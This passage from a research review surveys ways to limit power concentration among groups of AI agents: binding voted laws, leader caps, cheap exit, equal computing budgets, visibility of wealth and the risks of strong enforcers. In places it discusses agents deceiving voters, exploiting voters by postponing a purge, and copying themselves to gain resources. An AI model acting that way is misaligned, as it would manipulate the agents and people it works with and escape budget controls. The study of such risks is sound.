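In Faulkner and colleagues' simulation, agents could ignore the leader's policy. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave agents binding laws instead. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds and can propose laws, written as short computer programs, that limit catches, impose penalties, transfer money or expel a member. A law that wins a majority takes effect automatically.

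Rehm ran eight models five times in each condition and counted how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving. Expelled agents did not count as starving.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plenty of fish, no laws | 52.5% |
| Plenty of fish, laws by majority vote | 75.0% |
| Too few fish, no laws | 0% |
| Too few fish, laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Too few fish, one agent makes the laws | 15.0% |
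| Too few fish, vote plus a shared reserve | 27.5% |

The gain from laws when fish were plentiful is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Giving one agent the power to make laws did not help significantly either. A reserve of 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law, helped more, and agents with a reserve almost stopped proposing to expel anyone. Such a reserve could also make poor agents less dependent on a rich one, although Rehm did not test that.

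Egalitarian groups sometimes expel a would-be ruler, but AI agents seem reluctant to do so. Across the main runs, they passed 35 percent of proposed catch limits but only 1.6 percent of proposals whose preview named an agent to be expelled. Rehm then had agents vote on different versions of one law. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel immediately, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis.

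The agents were voting on whom to sacrifice because food was short, so they might be more willing to expel a bully. Still, the result suggests agreeing on the grounds for removing a leader before anyone knows who will lead. An ambitious agent could also exploit this tendency by postponing a purge to get it approved. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, even though most of them described the expulsion in their own words.

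### Limits on what a leader takes

Capping how much a leader can take directly limits exploitation. Groups in Borah's simulation generally lasted longer under a boss, whose take was capped, than under a king, and the human experiment it copies had results in the same direction.

A fixed cap becomes too generous when the resource shrinks. When Borah's stock is full, a boss that takes $30 leaves half of the sustainable $60 for the other three. When the stock falls to $60, the sustainable amount is $30, and the boss could take all of it within the rules. A cap set as a share of what the stock can replace would avoid this, but a leader could still give orders or favour its allies.

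### Cheap exit

If agents can leave easily, a leader that depends on their work has to treat them well. Some evidence for this comes from *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, which reanalyses several experiments where people played cooperation games with their neighbours in a network. Earnings were more unequal when people had to keep the same neighbours than when they could choose new ones, because the rich could go on exploiting the poor. Nobody in these games gave orders, so this is evidence about wealth rather than authority.

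AI agents can easily leave a coordinator only if they can take what they need with them. A team could keep a copy of its project record where every member can reach it, so that an agent that leaves doesn't lose its work.

Exit can also break up useful cooperation. Suppose ten agents maintain a database worth 3 units a round to each of them, and the work needs at least eight. Three of them find outside jobs worth 4 units. If all three leave, they gain 3 units in total, while the remaining seven lose 21. A notice period would give the others time to find replacements, but it would also keep an agent under a bad leader for longer.

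### Equal computing budgets

Equal budgets remove one reason for a particular agent to end up in charge. In the July 2026 organization, agents with more budget left were better placed to coordinate the others, which is indirect evidence for this.

Resources can concentrate even when agents start with equal budgets, if they can trade them. In the yard-sale model, everyone can start with 100 units and one agent still ends up with nearly all of them. Refilling budgets regularly and forbidding transfers would prevent this. The designer would also have to count an agent's copies against its budget, or the agent could get more resources by copying itself.

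The drawback is that resources can't go where they would do the most good. If four agents have 25 million tokens each and the most valuable job needs 40 million, none of them can finish it alone. Letting them pool tokens for a single job would help, but someone would then have to decide which job comes first.

### What agents can see

Levelling depends on agents noticing who has power, but making wealth visible can backfire. *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks* (Nishi, Shirado and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 1,462 people in groups of about 17. In each of ten rounds, participants could pay 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100 units, and some could then add or drop a neighbour. The researchers varied the groups' initial inequality and whether people could see their neighbours' wealth.

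When wealth was hidden, the Gini ended up at about 0.16 however unequal the group had been at the start. Much of the fall from higher starting values is arithmetic. If people start with 500 units on average and everyone earns another 1,500, a starting Gini of 0.4 drops to 0.1 without any redistribution. When wealth was visible, the final Gini was 0.10 higher than with hidden wealth in groups that had started at 0.4 and 0.04 higher in groups that had started at 0.2, but not significantly different in groups that had started equal.

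People's choices explain why. In very unequal groups with visible wealth, people richer than their neighbours cooperated less than poorer ones, whereas in groups that started equal, the richer ones cooperated more. Visible wealth also lowered cooperation by about 21 percentage points and average wealth by 490 units, nearly as much as people had started with.

Other experiments with people limit how far this result generalizes. In one part of *Resource sharing in technologically defined social networks*, showing participants how much their neighbours had received did not affect inequality. Chiang (2015), in *Good Samaritans in Networks*, found that inequality fell when very rich and very poor people were neighbours, because an obvious gap led the rich to share. In *Social networks affect redistribution decisions and polarization* (Tsvetkova, Olsson and Galesic, 2025), people voted for the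 most redistribution when the rich were most visible.

The effect of visibility may therefore depend on what people can do about what they see. Participants in Nishi and colleagues' study could only cooperate, refuse or change neighbours, while those in Tsvetkova and colleagues' study could vote to change the distribution. For AI agents, a designer could hide individual balances but publish a log of orders, transfers and punishments. That would help agents notice domination without encouraging them to constantly compare wealth. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

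Open communication can also work for or against hierarchy. Agents need to talk to organize a joint refusal, but a would-be leader can use the same channel to recruit followers, as the July coordinators did. In Faulkner and colleagues' simulation, GPT-4o groups that elected leaders from mostly self-interested candidates lasted 3.9 rounds when the prompt encouraged honesty and 1.8 when it allowed deception. Groups with other mixes of candidates did slightly better when deception was allowed.

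### The problem of the enforcer

Most of these designs need someone to collect the tax, punish attackers or remove a leader that refuses to step down. An enforcer strong enough to do this is itself a concentration of power. In Richards and colleagues' model, the government that best balanced wealth and equality in an unequal society held 24.5 percent of all wealth, about 6.5 times as much as the average citizen.

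Agents may prefer the more dangerous enforcers. When Richards and colleagues offered a choice between two institutions, 59 percent of agents joined the one with higher fees and 17 percent joined the one with lower fees. An institution that attacked non-members without cause attracted 87 percent, while an otherwise identical peaceful one attracted 8 percent. Once the aggressive institution had become strong, joining it was the safest choice. The institution then ran out of outsiders to attack, and the society ended up richer than one without institutions. This resembles Olson's stationary bandit, although the model does not guarantee that such an institution would stay harmless if its rules could change.

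A government needs less power to prevent theft than to stop theft that is already happening. When agents started with equal wealth and none of them were thieves, the governments that did best for citizens held no more than 3 percent of society's wealth. When a fifth of the agents were thieves, the governments that did best held between 27 and 31 percent.

Enforcement can also be divided among several agents. The aggressive institution did not become strong when another was already established, because the established one fought back. But rival institutions sometimes went to war over an attack on one member. Members can also enforce the rules themselves, as in the communities Ostrom studied. However, in the experiments that *The emergence of inequality in social groups* reanalyses, letting people punish one another increased inequality, because the cost of punishment took a larger share of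 poor people's wealth. A cost of 5 units is half the wealth of someone with 10, but only 0.5% of the wealth of someone with 1,000. A common fund could pay these costs.

In a digital environment, software can enforce a rule without giving any agent special powers, but this moves the power to whoever can change the software. The operator of Lei and Lei's platform changed the tax and the rewards within two days, and the agents had no vote on either. Publishing the code and requiring notice before changes would make the operator easier to check, but the operator would still control the rules.

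### How the designs compare

| Design | What it blocks | Main cost or risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Wealth building on itself | May slow growth | Strong in mathematics, weak for AI agents |
| Better odds for the poor and limits on stakes | Ruin through repeated losses | Someone must adjust every trade | Mathematics only |
| Shared reserve | Going under in a shortage | Agents must agree how to use it | Moderate for AI agents' survival, untested for power |
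| Revocable or expiring authority | Permanent submission | Leaders may plan less for the future | Calculation only |
| Elections | Being stuck with a bad leader | The same leader can keep winning | Moderate, from AI agents |
| Rotation | One agent holding on to a role | A small group can share the role | Weak, from single runs with AI agents |
| Cap on a leader's take | Exploitation | Leaves command untouched | Moderate, from AI agents and people |
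| Cheap exit | Exploitation of those who can't leave | Can break up useful cooperation | Moderate for wealth, from people |
| Equal computing budgets | Leadership based on a head start | Resources can't go where they help most | Weak and indirect, from AI agents |
| Hidden wealth | Persistence of early inequality | Makes rich agents harder to notice | Mixed, from people |
| Public log of orders | Unnoticed domination | Needs agents that read it and can respond | Untested |
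| Strong enforcer | Theft and rule-breaking | Becomes a ruler itself | Simulations with rule-based agents |
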